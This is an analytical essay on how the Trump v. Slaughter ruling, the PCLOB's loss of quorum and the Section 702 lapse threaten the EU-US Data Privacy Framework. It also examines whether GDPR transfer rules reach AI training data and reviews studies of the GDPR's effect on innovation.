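The Commission's 2023 decision states that the president may remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. That stopped being true on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss them at will.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It considered the FTC to be exercising that power when it issues binding regulations, decides some cases itself and sues companies in federal court, so the commissioners must answer to the president. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them from removal without cause. The FTC should have five commissioners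 from both parties but was down to two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review.

Before the ruling, a commissioner could vote to sue a certified American data broker that broke its promises to European customers, even if its owner was a friend of the president, and expect to keep her job. The president can now dismiss her for that vote, and the other commissioners know they could be dismissed too.

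The Court of Justice has ruled against EU member states that exposed their data protection authorities to this kind of pressure. In 2010, it ruled against Germany because state governments supervised some of these authorities, and held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise their independence. In 2014, it ruled against Hungary for ending a data protection commissioner's term early. The United States doesn't have to copy European institutions, but to uphold the framework, the Court would need to explain why it should accept a risk there that it rejected in Germany.

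Both campaigners and corporate lawyers see the danger. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) warned in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling could make European courts more likely to overturn the Commission's decision.

Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wrote to Commissioner Michael McGrath on 31 July. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, called an independent authority "one of the key elements" of adequacy and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework, but didn't ask it to suspend the adequacy decision.

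The officials in charge gave a partial answer at the November conference that Duball covered. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the situation was under "ongoing assessment" and mainly concerned the commercial side. Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department said that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments, and pointed to its existing orders and its letters to the Commission. He is right about the agency's powers, but the Europeans' objection is about its independence, because an agency with all the powers it had in 2023 could still hesitate to use them against the president's friends.

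### The case Schrems is preparing

In noyb's letter to the Commission, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argued that the EU treaties require independent supervision, but the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court now reads it, forbids Congress to provide it. He asked the Commission to plan an orderly repeal with transition periods and called a lawsuit a last resort.

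Schrems found Latombe's case "rather narrow" and wanted a broader review of American law, according to noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*. Duball reported that, as of 19 November 2026, Schrems had not yet filed his own challenge. Nash expects the next challenge to go through a national data protection authority, which would also let judges consider recent events.

That route is slow. Schrems II took 26 months from the Irish court's referral to the judgment, so a case referred by a national court in early 2027 would normally be decided in 2029. Latombe's appeal will probably be decided sooner, but he can't easily use *Slaughter*, because none of his four grounds concerns the FTC and his case is about the law as it stood in July 2023.

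### Does *Slaughter* also reach the review court?

noyb argues that it does. If Congress can't create an independent body within the executive branch, a president can't create one by executive order either. On this view, the Data Protection Review Court has lost its independence along with the FTC, and the framework fails on both sides.

Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, disagree for three reasons:

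1. *Slaughter* limits what Congress can impose on the president. It doesn't stop the executive from limiting itself, and older Supreme Court cases hold that the executive must follow its own regulations while they remain in force.
2. The majority expressly left open whether some officials who act as judges may have protection from dismissal.
3. The review court's judges are "inferior officers", appointed by the attorney general with a narrow task. The Supreme Court has allowed protection for such officers before and didn't overrule those cases.

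Those who defended this design in 2022, when many campaigners insisted on an act of Congress, have some stake in its success. Their first reason is still strong. By the same reasoning, a court created by Congress might now be more vulnerable than one that rests on the executive's own rules, which is the reverse of a familiar criticism.

The other two reasons offer less certainty. The Supreme Court left a question open that could be decided either way. The three dissenting justices asked why the majority's logic wouldn't also cover judges outside the ordinary courts, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may have cast doubt on the protection of inferior officers.

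Even if all three reasons are correct, they don't solve the older problem that the executive can change its own rules. Christakis and colleagues point out that the attorney general would need a public, reasoned procedure to repeal the regulation that created the court. The president could revoke Executive Order 14086 more easily. Nash notes that Trump revoked more than 80 orders on the first day of his second term. Executive Order 14086 wasn't among them, and Nash thinks its repeal unlikely unless the president wants to end the adequacy decision.

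### An oversight board with one member

On 27 January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) announced that the White House had dismissed three of its members, including the chair, according to EPIC (2025), an American privacy group. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained on the five-seat board, which needs three members for a quorum.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended their reinstatement. It then put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

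*Slaughter* makes the two members' case harder but may not decide it. The Supreme Court preserved an exception for bodies that only investigate and inform, which is mostly what the board does. But the law that created the board never expressly protected its members from dismissal, so they could lose even if the exception applies.

The board still publishes reports. Before it lost its quorum, it adopted rules that let its staff continue without one. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the board's April report, which supported Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden said no one should "fall for it". The board has also met McGrath to discuss its role in the framework, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

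The board's role in choosing the review court's judges matters more to European judges than its staff's output. The General Court relied on the requirement that the attorney general consult the board, whose membership had to be bipartisan. The review court's first judges took office in late 2023 for four-year terms, so the attorney general will have to reappoint or replace them around the end of 2027. If Williams is still the board's only member then, the attorney general will be consulting one person, from the president's own party.

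### The lapse of Section 702

Congress let Section 702 expire at the end of 12 June 2026. Little changed at first, as McDaniel (2026) had explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. A special court authorises the collection for a year at a time, and the law lets it continue until the current authorisation runs out, even if the statute lapses first. The current authorisations last into March 2027, so American providers must keep handing over data until then or risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

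The dispute in Congress was mainly about Americans' privacy rather than Europeans'. Reformers wanted agents to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages that the programme had swept up. Negotiators seemed close to a compromise when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law. Pulte's appointment matters for the framework because the officer who first examines Europeans' complaints works for the director, although the director is barred from interfering.

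A lasting lapse of Section 702 would protect some European data more than other data. If an Italian company's emails were stored on a provider's server in Virginia, for example, the NSA could no longer use Section 702 to make the provider hand over the emails once the certifications had expired. It would need another legal power, probably one that requires a court order for an individual target.

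Ending Section 702 would not give emails travelling through an undersea cable any more protection, because Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect data abroad without a court's approval. The order can't force companies to help, but agencies might then use it more. Nash worries that Order 12333 could become a way around the framework while the oversight board is weak. The safeguards in the 2022 order still apply to this collection, but no court approves the programme each year.

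A lapse should therefore improve the case for equivalence somewhat, because the framework mainly concerns data that companies send to the United States. But the improvement begins only in March 2027, and a renewal would cancel it. McDaniel reports that the government, by its own count, draws on Section 702 for over 60% of the president's daily briefing. That gives it a strong reason to want the power back. Judges who rule on a new Schrems case will look at whatever Congress has enacted by then.

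### The day after an annulment

When the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield, it refused to keep it in force for a transition period. If the Court annulled the DPF in the same way, exporters would be unable to rely on it from the day of the judgment. Their remaining options would depend on the Court's reasons for annulling it.

| Data flow | If the FTC is the reason | If surveillance is the reason |
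|---|---|---|
| Data sent only under the DPF | Stops until the exporter finds another legal tool | Stops, and a contract alone may not be enough to restart it |
| Data sent under standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules | Continues | Stops unless the exporter can prevent access that EU law forbids |
| Encrypted backups whose keys stay in Europe | Continue under clauses | Can probably continue under clauses |
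| A hotel booking or another transfer a customer needs | Continues | Continues |

If the court struck down the DPF because of the FTC, exporters that relied on the DPF alone would have to switch to standard contractual clauses. Lewis Silkin notes that many companies' contracts already name these clauses as a fallback, so the switch could be almost automatic.

Standard contractual clauses don't depend on the FTC, because European authorities supervise the exporter and the people whose data is transferred can enforce the contract. Christakis and colleagues argue that the review court would also survive this kind of annulment, since Europeans' access to it rests on a separate American designation of the EU. They add that most transfers from the EU to the United States already use these clauses. A failure on the commercial side would therefore be expensive and inconvenient, especially for small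 companies, but most data would keep moving.

If the Court struck down the framework because of American surveillance, standard clauses would face the same objection. An exporter may use them only if the recipient can keep its promises under local law, and the Court would just have found that American law doesn't protect the data adequately. The clauses met this objection after Schrems II, when Austria's data protection authority found, in a decision published in January 2022, that a website had unlawfully sent visitors' data to the United States through Google Analytics, a tool for measuring web traffic. The website had signed standard clauses with Google, but they couldn't stop American intelligence agencies from demanding the data.

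OpenAI and Anthropic appear to rely mainly on standard contractual clauses, so losing the DPF alone would change little for them. A ruling against US surveillance would cause AI services particular trouble. European customers would need to prevent US intelligence agencies from accessing their prompts, and neither encryption nor a European data centre would guarantee that if an American company ran the model.

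If a court struck down the framework, many companies would probably keep transferring data until a regulator stopped them. Ireland's authority took almost three years after Schrems II to order Meta to suspend its transfers. It also told Meta to stop storing in the United States the data it had sent there unlawfully, so a company that waited might have to bring data back.

### The rulings that would settle it

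Latombe's appeal will probably be decided first. If the Court of Justice upholds the review court and accepts after-the-fact review of bulk collection, companies that use standard contractual clauses will be much safer, and Schrems will have to base his arguments on the FTC and on events since 2023. If it annuls the framework on those grounds, the United States will need stronger safeguards before companies can rely on either the framework or the clauses again. A ruling that Latombe had no right to sue would leave both issues unresolved.

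A national court would have to refer a separate case on the FTC's independence to the Court of Justice. The Court would then have to decide whether a third country's main privacy regulator must be independent of its government, or whether private complaints bodies, arbitration and ordinary courts can make up for a lack of independence. The Commission could avoid the ruling by changing its adequacy decision first, but it would have to find an American enforcer whose leaders the president can't dismiss.

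The framework's survival may also depend on the US Supreme Court. If it ruled that the president could dismiss inferior officers and executive-branch judges at will, the review court's independence would depend entirely on the executive's willingness to follow its own rules. The Court of Justice would then have to decide whether a promise that the next president could withdraw is enough.

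## Do transfer rules reach AI training data?

If the Court of Justice annulled the Data Privacy Framework (DPF), American developers could probably keep scraping European websites much as they do now. When a crawler in Virginia copies a page from a Spanish website, probably no one has made a "transfer" in the legal sense. Annulment would cause much more trouble for Meta, whose Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' posts.

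A lot of European text reaches American developers without any European company sending it to them. Writing on transfers and AI often starts instead with companies that export data. *Cross-Border Data Transfers for AI Development Post-Schrems II* (Virtanen, 2025), for example, examines how European companies can train AI on global datasets while satisfying the transfer rules, which is the right question for a company that sends its own dataset to an American cloud.

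### Three separate questions

Ana, a teacher in Seville, posts in a public forum for tenants under her own name. She mentions her street and asks how to fight a rent increase. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI developer may train on her post has to answer three questions:

1. Does the GDPR apply to what the developer does with the post?
2. If so, is the processing lawful? The developer needs a legal ground, and must also follow rules such as those on informing people.
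3. Has someone transferred the post to a third country? If so, that organisation needs an adequacy decision, contractual clauses or another transfer tool.

A deal between Brussels and Washington covers only data transfers. The AI clause that member states want to add to the GDPR is about whether processing is lawful and wouldn't change what counts as a transfer.

A company can also break the GDPR without any transfer. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, an American company with no office in Europe, scrapes photographs of faces from the web. The authority objected that Clearview had no legal ground for building its database and hadn't properly informed the people in it, and an adequacy decision would not have fixed either problem.

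### The board's three conditions

The GDPR doesn't define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has proposed a test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place only if all of these are true:

- The exporter is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
- The exporter sends the data to a separate organisation, or otherwise makes it available to one.
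- The recipient is in a third country, even if the GDPR also applies to it directly.

In the board's examples, whether a transfer occurs depends on whether two organisations are involved. A woman in Rome who types her address into a foreign company's clothing website makes no transfer, because a customer isn't an exporter. If she books a New York hotel through a European travel agency, the agency makes a transfer when it sends her details to the hotel. An employee of a Polish company who opens its files on a business trip abroad makes no transfer, because he is part of the company, but there would be a transfer if an outside contractor did the same.

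Companies in the same group can count as separate organisations under the transfer rules. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. An AI company can't avoid the rules just by keeping a dataset in Dublin if engineers at its American parent log in to use it.

Oddly, this means that a chatbot company needs a transfer tool for European users' prompts if it receives them through a European subsidiary, but not if it collects them directly from abroad. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary makes a transfer when it passes European users' conversations to its American parent. If a Texas start-up with no European subsidiary sells its chatbot in Spain, no transfer occurs when a Spanish user types a prompt.

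The start-up still has to obey the rest of the GDPR. The board expects it to consider risks in its own country, such as excessive government access, and the start-up may have to conclude that some processing there would be unlawful. If it pays another company to store the prompts, that is a transfer even if both companies are in Texas, because the board applies the transfer rules to recipients "in the same or another third country".

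### The parish website

The main ruling on whether publishing something online counts as a transfer long predates the GDPR. In 1998, Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, set up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, mentioning that one of them had injured her foot and was working part-time. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor, partly for transferring personal data to third countries without permission, and she appealed.

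The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) held that Lindqvist had processed personal data, including health data, but hadn't transferred it. The judges didn't believe that the 1995 data protection directive was meant to treat putting data on a web page as a "transfer", even if people in other countries could read it. According to the extract of the judgment on INTERLEX, a legal database, they reasoned that otherwise every such page would be a transfer to every third country with internet access.

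The ruling has limits. The judges referred to an individual in Lindqvist's position, and relied partly on how undeveloped the internet was when the directive was written. Her pages were also on a European host. The Court didn't decide whether the hosting company itself had made a transfer, according to an early analysis on Mondaq.

EU lawmakers knew about the web when they adopted the GDPR in 2016, but they still left "transfer" undefined. They may have accepted *Lindqvist* or just avoided the subject. The practical reason for not treating online publication as a transfer is still a good one. If it were a transfer, a Spanish newspaper would need a legal tool for each third country where someone could read its website.

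### An American developer scrapes the post

The GDPR probably applies to an American developer that scrapes Ana's forum and does business in Europe. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh expects European authorities to claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that scrape EU websites, particularly those with any European office or subsidiary.

A transfer is harder to find. The forum's operator would have to be the exporter, but it only published the post for everyone to read, which isn't a transfer under the reasoning in *Lindqvist*.

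There is a reasonable argument that the transfer rules do cover scraping. An exporter can make data available without sending it, and the developer takes the post from the forum rather than from Ana, so the clothing website isn't a close comparison. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the board's 2021 draft made an exception for data that people disclose on their own initiative, which suggested the rules might apply when the foreign company takes the initiative, as a scraper does. The board dropped this wording from its final version but didn't add an example about scraping. Hengesbaugh also thinks authorities could read the transfer rules as covering scraping that takes place outside the EU.

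The argument that scraping is not a transfer is stronger, because the rules are written for an exporter that can check the recipient and sign a contract with it. A forum operator can't do either with a developer whose crawler it doesn't know about. If the operator gives the developer an account for downloading posts in bulk, however, it would need a transfer tool, because the board lists creating an account as a way to make data available.

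Losing the American adequacy decision wouldn't affect ordinary scraping, because the developer never relied on it.

### What the web-scraping guidelines leave out

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026, don't settle whether transfer rules reach AI training data. They describe scraped text as being "transferred" into storage, but don't discuss what follows if the storage is in another country or explain when the GDPR applies to a scraper outside Europe. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October, so the final version may include more.

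The draft is mostly about whether scraping is lawful. Before collecting anything, a developer should set precise criteria and exclude unsuitable sites, such as social networks used mainly by children. It should also exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping, for instance through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. After collection, it should filter out details such as phone numbers and, where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data.

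Ana's reasonable expectations matter too. She can reasonably expect developers to copy her post if her forum is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and warns users that it may happen, but not if the forum blocks crawlers and forbids the use of posts for AI. A missing robots.txt file doesn't mean she has consented.

A developer that scrapes millions of pages may be able to publish a notice instead of contacting everyone, but this exception is limited. In one of the board's examples, a company that collects recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must notify each of them.

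The board also gives developers some idea of what would pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. A company training a text model could generally pass if it used only freely accessible material that people had clearly made public, respected copyright, limited memorisation and made it easy for people to exercise their rights. A company that collected voice recordings for a voice generator and took no extra precautions against misuse would fail.

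For sensitive data, the board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. A developer that collects such data only incidentally may have to prevent harm within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", rather than guarantee that it never collects any. It must still filter its sources, delete any sensitive data it finds, test whether people can extract such data from the model and monitor the model's answers. The comparison is debatable because a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the board acknowledges, whereas a search engine can remove a link on request.

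The law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) calls the draft guidelines a practical step forward but concludes that large-scale training still conflicts with individual rights. An American developer subject to the GDPR faces these demands whether or not the EU-US Data Privacy Framework survives.

### An Irish subsidiary sends the post to California

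Ana might instead have posted in a public group on a large social network. The network's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data and sends her post to the parent company in California to train a model. This is clearly a transfer, because the Irish company is subject to the GDPR and gives the data to a separate company in a third country.

The DPF covers the transfer if the parent has certified. Otherwise, the group can use standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules. However, the Commission wrote the 2021 clauses for recipients that aren't already subject to the GDPR, and an American parent that runs a service for Europeans may well be subject to it. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was preparing another set for such recipients. A parent that could no longer use the DPF might therefore have to rely on clauses written for companies in a different legal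 position.

The board's draft on scraping doesn't cover training on data that an organisation already holds. Social networks, which have some of the largest collections of personal writing, therefore have to work from the GDPR itself and the board's more general advice.

The group could train the model in Ireland to avoid exporting the posts. But if the finished weights contained personal data, sending them to California would also be a transfer.

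### A university uploads a dataset

Linguists at a university in Salamanca include Ana's post in a dataset of informal Spanish and upload the dataset to an American hosting site. Storing data with a foreign cloud company is a transfer, so the university needs a transfer tool. It can rely on the DPF if the host has certified for this kind of data, and the main alternative is contractual clauses. Without an adequacy decision, the university would have to agree clauses with the host or move the dataset to a European host.

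*Lindqvist* suggests that the university would not be making a transfer if it published the dataset from its own server in Salamanca, even though the American developer could download the same file from either place.

Restricting access could create more transfers. If the university reviewed applications and gave approved researchers a password, it would be making the data available to identifiable organisations, and would need a transfer tool to cover each recipient in a third country. Open publication avoids that paperwork but would be harder to justify under the GDPR's other rules, because anyone could use the data for any purpose.

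### Someone in Nairobi downloads the weights

A laboratory in Paris trains a model on Ana's post without sending the data abroad. It then publishes the weights, and a software company in Nairobi downloads them. If the weights contain no personal data, the transfer rules don't apply.

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when an AI model counts as anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data even if nobody can look up a record there. A model is anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract personal data directly from it, or obtain such data through prompts, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely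 to use.

The laboratory needs evidence to claim that its model is anonymous. It might test whether the model repeats training text, or whether an attacker can work out that a particular person's data was in the training set. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists those attacks. Published weights may need tougher tests than an internal model, because anyone who downloads them can attack them by any method. Some models, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can't qualify as anonymous.

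Ana's post appears only once in the training data, so it may be impossible to extract from the model's weights. But the weights could still count as personal data because someone else's address appears on hundreds of pages.

Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model doesn't store personal data because training leaves only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. This describes the file accurately but doesn't explain why people can sometimes recover the original information. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The board's approach deals with such cases better because, like the American rule on chatbots trained on sensitive data, it depends on what someone could get out of the model.

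Even if the weights contain personal data, it is unclear whether the Nairobi download is a transfer. The laboratory made the data available to a company in a third country, but it did so by publishing it to the world, as Lindqvist did. A direct licence to the Kenyan company would much more clearly be a transfer. Kenya has no EU adequacy decision, so the laboratory would need contractual clauses or another safeguard, and it couldn't sign clauses with everyone who downloads a public file.

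| Route | Is there a transfer? | Which tool covers it? | Effect of losing the American adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer scrapes the post | Probably not | None needed if there is no transfer | None on the scraping |
| An Irish subsidiary sends it to its American parent | Yes | The DPF if the parent has certified; otherwise clauses or binding corporate rules | The group needs another tool, which a ruling about surveillance could also undermine |
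| A European university uploads it to an American host | Yes, to the host | The DPF if the host has certified; otherwise usually clauses | The university needs clauses or a European host |
| A company in Nairobi downloads weights trained in Europe | Not if the weights are anonymous; otherwise disputed | Clauses for a direct licence; none that suits a public download | None, unless the weights are on an American host |

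### What happens to an unlawfully trained model

If a developer trained a model without a legal ground, a European authority can fine it or temporarily restrict the processing. According to the EDPB's opinion, the authority can also order the developer to delete the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where that isn't possible, it can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

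Companies that use another developer's model may also be affected. If a Belgian insurer uses the Paris laboratory's model and the weights contain personal data, the insurer should check how the laboratory obtained the data and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warns that companies that skip this check can face enforcement themselves. An insurer probably can't examine billions of words of training text, so it will probably depend on the developer's documents and public rulings.

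If the laboratory trained unlawfully but made the model anonymous, however, the board thinks the breach shouldn't affect later use of the model, because the GDPR doesn't apply to a model that processes no personal data. The laboratory could still face penalties for the training. But if an authority only fined it, the laboratory could keep a valuable product built on data it had no right to use.

The board's analysis covers developers that lack a legal ground but doesn't consider unlawful transfers. It therefore remains unclear whether a European authority could order a company to delete a model because its training data was sent to the US without a valid transfer tool. South Korea ordered this remedy against Alipay, but under Korean law.

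### Meta's training on European posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It intended to begin on 26 June. Users could opt out before then, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The commission raised concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan.

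Meta returned with a revised plan after the EDPB's opinion that December. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the improvements it obtained, including an easier objection form, longer notice, measures to remove identifying details and filters on the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well these worked. It let the training go ahead but didn't formally rule that it was lawful.

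The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before its new start date, 27 May 2025. Hamburg's authority was preparing its own ban for German users, which would have lasted at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records the organisation's three main objections: that Meta hadn't shown the training to be necessary and proportionate, that it would unlawfully process sensitive data, and that it would combine Facebook and Instagram data in breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms.

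On 23 May, the court rejected all three. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, taking into account that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. It also held that putting partly de-identified fragments from both services into one unstructured dataset didn't count as combining them, because Meta wasn't linking the same person's two accounts. Hamburg's authority then dropped its plan.

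The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing, and Taylor Wessing considers its reasoning relevant to any company that trains AI on customer data. But the court made only a summary assessment, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. Its decision covered public posts but not users' conversations with Meta's chatbot, which Meta also planned to use.

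Verbraucherzentrale NRW didn't object to sending the posts to the United States. Such an objection would have had little chance of succeeding while the DPF was in force, and the court could decide the case without considering the framework.

Later challenges have not produced a fuller answer. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected an urgent request by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, to stop the training, ruling that SOMI had waited too long to seek it. *Meta faces mounting legal challenges over AI training and digital advertising* (Alsaidi, 2026) describes growing legal pressure from media organisations and publishers. These groups have different interests from users worried about their posts, and publishers' complaints about AI training usually concern copyright.

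### The Irish inquiry into Grok

The DPC took a harder line with X, formerly Twitter, over xAI's chatbot, Grok. In August 2024, it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the case ended in September after X made that commitment permanent.

In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X's Irish subsidiary had lawfully processed public posts to train Grok. That inquiry was still open in February 2026, when the DPC began a separate one into sexualised images of real people made with Grok.

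As with Meta, the DPC focused on the legal basis and on what users knew, rather than on transfers. But transfer rules could easily have become Meta's main obstacle if the DPF had not taken effect before the deadline in the DPC's 2023 suspension order. Meta might then have had to train on those posts in Europe and show that the finished weights contained no personal data before sending them to California.

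## Do data protection rules slow AI development?

The GDPR has probably slowed some AI development in Europe, especially at young companies that depend on personal data. But no one has reliably measured its effect on large generative models. The best-known studies use data that ends between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their main results also come from years when a data transfer deal with the United States was in force, so another deal wouldn't remove the negative effects they found.

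Supporters of looser rules, including Mario Draghi, believe the GDPR is causing Europe to fall behind in AI. Others blame scarce capital, a lack of computing power and a divided market. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, thinks weaker rights for AI users are unlikely to help Europe's technology market catch up with America's.

### How researchers isolate the law's effect

Europe had fewer large technology companies than the United States long before the GDPR, so researchers usually compare how each changed after the law, a method economists call "difference in differences". If investors made 100 deals a month in each place before the law, then 110 in Europe and 130 in the United States afterwards, European deals would be about 15% below the number they would have reached at the American pace.

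Comparing growth in the EU with growth in a place outside it can show the GDPR's effect only if the two would have grown at the same pace without the law. If something else changed in one of them after May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, researchers can mistake the effect of that change for the effect of the law.

### Cloud storage, apps and venture capital

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones in the same industry, excluding multinationals. It uses a global cloud provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power, relative to the American ones.

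The 2026 revision of "Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production: Evidence from the GDPR" estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 22%, close to the 20% that Draghi cited. Production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most companies spend little on data. Larger companies had smaller cost increases. AI developers need far more data than most companies, so the average is less informative about them.

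In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review, Martin and von Grafenstein reject the estimate. The largest fall in storage was among manufacturers, although software and service companies usually handle more personal data. The reviewers also point out that American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while Europe's stagnated. American companies may have stored more data because they were building more AI, which would make the storage gap partly a result of Europe's weakness in AI, not its cause. Demirer and colleagues checked for price differences and for customers switching providers, but neither check rules this out.

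In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. The researchers attribute both changes to the law, but their study has a serious weakness. They had no comparable group of apps outside the law's reach, so they relied heavily on the timing.

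The GDPR may have driven some developers out of Google's Play Store, but the estimate that it drove out a third of all apps is probably far too high. Google was also changing its review process and removing low-quality apps. Martin and von Grafenstein add that Apple's store had no similar wave of departures, and that Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue.

The evidence on venture capital is stronger. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in European and American technology companies from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that depended more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison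 with the rest of the world gave similar results.

MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* quotes the researchers' caveat that some of the money may have gone to American companies. If an investor drops a company in Berlin and backs one in Boston, the European total falls and the American total rises, so a comparison of the two counts the same decision twice and overstates Europe's loss.

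Some of the same researchers used a more careful design in a later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025). They compared data-heavy industries with other industries in both Europe and the United States, which helps to exclude the effects of events that hit the whole European economy. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. But NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that deals combining American and European investors became more common.

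### What patents reveal about AI

Studies of AI itself mostly count patents. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) examined patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. They separated data-intensive methods, mainly deep learning, from methods that need less data, such as training on synthetic examples or adapting a model built for another task. They compared applicants that did more business in the EU with those that did less.

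Patent applicants more exposed to the GDPR moved towards methods that need less data. The blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* reports that after 2018 their data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and their data-intensive ones fell by 1.5 points. Martin and von Grafenstein report that EU companies' total AI patenting fell by 1.1% and that American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving methods. The law seems to have shifted some European research towards these methods without giving Europe an advantage in them.

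Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) found a much larger effect in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*. Using nearly 560,000 American patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, they estimate that countries under the GDPR produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the comparison would predict.

However, they start counting the law's effect in 2011, five years before the EU adopted it, because they expect inventors to respond to a law's announcement. Deep learning grew rapidly from 2012, led largely by laboratories in North America and later China, so their estimate may include much of that boom. They report that the effect also holds with 2016 or 2018 as the starting year, but the boom was still continuing then. They also left out Israel, Japan and South Korea because those countries had similarly strict privacy laws. Including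 them as a separate group could have shown whether AI can grow quickly under such laws.

The main opposing study, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found that AI patents grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. But it compared the average for 2016–2020 with 2021 alone, to test the EU's AI Act, which was only a proposal in 2021. The result shows that European AI patenting was growing quickly while the GDPR was in force, though it might have grown faster without the GDPR.

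One study of the GDPR examined patents in computer security and cryptography. The number of these patents grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States, but among patents with an international group of applicants or inventors, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. Privacy laws create demand for this technology, so its growth is weak evidence of whether those laws hold back language models.

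Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending, and that divided capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain most of it. However, their regulation index covers product market rules, not data protection. The estimate therefore supports the argument about capital but doesn't show that the GDPR has little effect on research spending.

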